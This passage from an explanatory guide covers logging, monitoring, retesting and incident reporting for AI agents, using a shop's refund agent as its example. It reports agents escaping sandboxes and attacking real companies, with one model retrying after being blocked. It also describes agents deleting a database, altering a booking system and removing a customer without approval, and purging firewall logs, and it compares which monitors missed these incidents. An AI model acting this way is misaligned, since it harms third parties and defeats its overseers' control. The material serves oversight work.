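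The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs. This gives weaker protection if the agents share a model, because they will probably make many of the same mistakes. A check against the payment service's records is more independent. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentioned live monitoring, logs of actions and their outcomes, and a way to halt an agent. The shop needs all three before the agent handles money.

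### What to record

Each action should leave a record that lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct who did what, and with whose authority.

| Field | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own identity | Refund agent 2, with its model, prompt and tool versions | Which agent and version acted |
| Person it acts for | The logged-in customer who asked | Whether that person had a right to the result |
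| Permissions at the time | Refunds up to $50, 40 a day | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
| Data touched | One order and one courier's email | Whose data may have leaked, and where hostile text came from |
| Action | Refund of $32 to the original card | What the agent tried to do |
| Approval | The employee's name, or the rule that allowed it | Whether a person saw this particular action |
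| Result | The payment service's confirmation number | What changed |

Operators should record the result of each action from the service that received the request, because an agent's report of what it did may be wrong. They should also record permissions with every action, because public incident records lack this information.

The agent shouldn't be able to change the log. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

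Logs can also grow too large to use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents produce long chains of reasoning and a lot of repeated context, which makes it hard to extract useful information. A short structured record of each action, linked to the full transcript, is easier to search. The record can hold, for example, an order number instead of the customer's address, so the log doesn't become another store of sensitive data.

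Much of this record is lost when users share an account. Suppose two agents and four employees all use an account called "support". In one month it issues 3,000 refunds, 6 of them wrong, so the account's error rate is 0.2%. If one agent issued 500 of the refunds and made all 6 errors, its own rate is 1.2%, and it should lose its access. But the account name in the log doesn't identify that agent, and disabling its login would lock out the other five users. An outsider who stole the password would also look like a normal user.

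The guidance therefore recommends giving every agent its own identity and keys, keeping a register of them, and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it. Even with separate identities, an agent's login may not show which customer or employee it was working for, so the record needs to name them as well as the agent.

### Why most alerts are false

A complete log is too long for people to read, so companies use software, often another language model, to flag suspicious actions. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the software flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

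Real alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

The monitor raises about 10,000 alerts, and fewer than 1 in 100 flags a harmful action. Reviewing them takes about 500 hours at three minutes each. The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless actions produces most of the alerts.

| Monitor | Alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real | Harmful actions missed |
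|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of harmful and 1% of harmless actions | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Flags 99% of harmful and 1% of harmless actions | 10,098 | 99 | 1.0% | 1 |
| Flags 90% of harmful and 0.1% of harmless actions | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% | 10 |
| First monitor, then a second check on its alerts | 581 | 81 | 13.9% | 19 |

The second check in the last row keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. It cuts the reviewers' work by 94% but misses 9 more harmful actions. The check is still worth using if reviewers given all 10,000 alerts would stop reading carefully after the first few hundred, because they would then probably miss more than 9 harmful actions themselves.

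The shop can also reduce false alerts by monitoring only refunds and outgoing messages. Sending a message to a new address is more likely to do serious damage than looking up a delivery date. With this restriction, the monitor skips most harmless actions and so can't flag them by mistake, but it will miss harm done in other ways.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can hold an action until someone approves it, or let it through and flag it for review. Only holding the action prevents the harm, but then every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. If each task takes 20 actions and the monitor wrongly holds 1% of actions, about 18% of tasks will be interrupted at least once.

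Later review is enough when someone can reverse the damage. Staff can correct a wrong note on an order the next morning, but they can't take back an address once a stranger has read it. An agent can also act too fast for a person to intervene. The one that deleted PocketOS's production database took about nine seconds. The shop could block suspicious messages to outsiders, hold suspicious refunds for an hour, and review changes to notes daily.

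Neither method reveals what the monitor missed. In the example, the monitor left about 990,000 actions unflagged, 10 of which were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 of these actions has about a 1% chance of including a harmful one. Even a sample of 3,000 with no harmful actions would rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000, so there could still be nearly 1,000 harmful actions.

Sampling works better when it targets the actions most likely to be harmful. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged actions are messages to new addresses, and they include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. Reading 1,000 of those messages gives an 83% chance of finding at least one harmful message. The shop should still read a few ordinary actions, in case it is wrong about which actions are risky. Customers' complaints and the monthly bank statement are also useful because they don't depend on the monitor.

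### Anthropic's search of its stored transcripts

Anthropic had to review past actions on a much larger scale when it looked for incidents like those in its hacking tests. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the January incident because that transcript was not among them. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs that could have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. A better monitor would also have missed the incident, because it would have read the same incomplete collection.

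Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is a useful check on the method, but four is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that finds only about half of such incidents could plausibly have found all four. They weren't a random sample, since Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The first stage also selected for internet access, so the result is much weaker evidence about harm an agent might do inside a company's own network.

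The January incident was discovered seven months later only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have repeated the search.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. None of these monitors had been protecting the tests where the incidents occurred.

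| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers that block hacking requests in released models | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions | Caught | Caught | Mostly missed |
| Later review for sabotage and extreme recklessness | Probably missed | Caught | Caught |

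Auto mode and the later review failed on different incidents, so together they would have covered all three. This is a good reason to combine monitors that work differently, since a second copy of either would have added little.

The two monitors that caught everything need more scrutiny before anyone relies on them. Anthropic doesn't use the hacking classifiers or auto mode in tests of hacking ability because they flag too much legitimate work. It reports that the new monitors catch such behaviour reliably but gives no false-alarm rate for them in this comparison, so readers can't work out how many alerts they would raise. Anthropic also chose and ran the comparison itself, after it knew what had happened.

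How an agent responds to a block also matters. In a limited number of replays with auto mode, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do, which helps only if someone is there to answer.

A company should also specify what a detection rate measures. In the figures behind the table, the later review flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. That would be a poor rate for isolated actions, but a monitor has many chances to catch a long attack, and one flag can be enough to bring in a person. A blocking monitor needs to catch more, because the actions it lets through may do the damage. Anthropic has since added another classifier for such incidents to the later review of its internal use, and plans to make the existing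 classifier more robust.

### When to test again

The joint guidance recommends evaluating agents throughout development and under changes in models, tools and access. The shop can decide in advance which checks each change requires.

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or version | All behaviour tests, including ordinary tasks |
| New tool | Review of the tool's credentials, the data check for new destinations, and tests that combine it with existing tools |
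| New permission | Direct attempts at what should still fail, and tasks that might tempt the agent to misuse it |
| New data source | A sample for missing labels, marker records, and attack tests if outsiders can write to it |
| New standing instructions | Behaviour tests, including cases where the agent should act without asking |

A small addition can make old test results obsolete. An agent that can read supplier prices but only write internal notes has no way to send those prices to a customer. Once the shop adds an email tool, the agent can send out data from every store it can read, even though its read access hasn't changed.

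A model provider can update a model or change a default setting, and a supplier can add functions to a tool, without the shop knowing. The shop should fix the versions where it can, record them with each action, and run a short set of tests every night to detect unannounced changes. It also needs a full review on a schedule. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only at first release, and other agents come to trust its outputs so gradually that no single change would have prompted a new test.

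Retests have to be large enough to detect the difference that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 2,300 runs of each version. With 200 runs of each, it would expect 2 failures from the old version and 4 from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. If it can't do more runs, it can return the agent to writing drafts for a few weeks and collect the evidence from real requests. It can also get more cases by replaying recent requests in the copy, as OpenAI does with conversations.

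California law also imposes a duty when models change, but only on developers of the most advanced models. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and each describes in its own published framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification. A shop that adds a refund tool to another company's model has no such duty, even if the tool changes the shop's risk far more than a new model would.

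### Turning a failure into a permanent test

Companies can learn from failures that involve no attacker, such as one in August 2026. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it couldn't undo the removal.

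To turn this failure into a test, the assistant's developer would first save the records and work out which of the events leading to it were necessary. The developer would then recreate the situation in a copy of the booking system with invented customers. The old version of the assistant must fail the test at least some of the time, because if it always passes, the test hasn't reproduced the problem.

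The pass condition should describe the outcome. Here, the user's booking may change within the gym's rules, and every other customer's place must stay the same. A condition that only forbids deleting people from waiting lists would pass an agent that moved them to the bottom instead. The developer should also write variations of the test, such as a restaurant with one free table or a fully booked clinic, and hide some of them from the people who repair the agent. If the agent passes the original test but fails the hidden variations, the repair was too narrow.

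In the control version, the user asks the agent to give up the user's own place on the waiting list, and the agent should comply. The developer then runs the whole set before every release, as Anthropic now does with its simulated versions of the summer's incidents.

The number of runs needed to test a repair depends on how often the failure occurred before it. Fifty clean runs are strong evidence of improvement if the old version failed in 12 of 50, but show almost nothing if it failed once in 1,000. A permanent test also loses value as developers train newer models on similar cases, so the test set needs new variations from time to time. The repair may be to another part of the system instead of the model. For example, the gym could have its booking system refuse changes to other customers' places, and the developer would then test both the refusal and how the agent responds to it.

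### Who has to report an incident

The AI-specific reporting laws in California and the EU apply mostly to companies that develop models, and they cover far fewer incidents than a good internal log would.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

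The definition is narrow. Tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The loss of Replit's database would not have qualified. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the attack on Hugging Face, so whether it qualified probably depends on the last category.

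According to the text of the law on CounselStack, an incident report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 1 January 2027 the state will publish only anonymised summaries each year. Researchers are therefore unlikely to get the details about permissions that existing incident collections lack.

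California has other ways to act. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state's attorney general called "entirely foreseeable". The claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

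The EU has separate rules for models and for high-risk uses of AI. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines:

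| Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or stolen model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Providers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These rules are broader than California's because they cover serious cyberattacks even when nobody is injured.

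The rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, are less clear. Article 73 of the AI Act requires their providers to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days at most (SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). If the company using the system can't reach the provider within 24 hours, it must report the incident itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

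Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so the article seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are listed as postponed, though, so the duty to report probably has little practical effect yet. A company whose system may be high-risk should still get legal advice before relying on this reading.

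It is also unclear how far the Act covers incidents during testing. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing phase, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Formal proceedings may soon test this question. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had briefed the Commission before their incidents became public, but those remarks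 don't show whether either company met a reporting deadline.

The shop doesn't train models, and a customer-service agent that issues small refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk, so these laws probably don't require the shop to report a failure. Data protection law still applies. If the agent sends EU customers' addresses to a stranger, the shop generally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. To explain whose addresses leaked, the shop needs a log of the data the agent handled.
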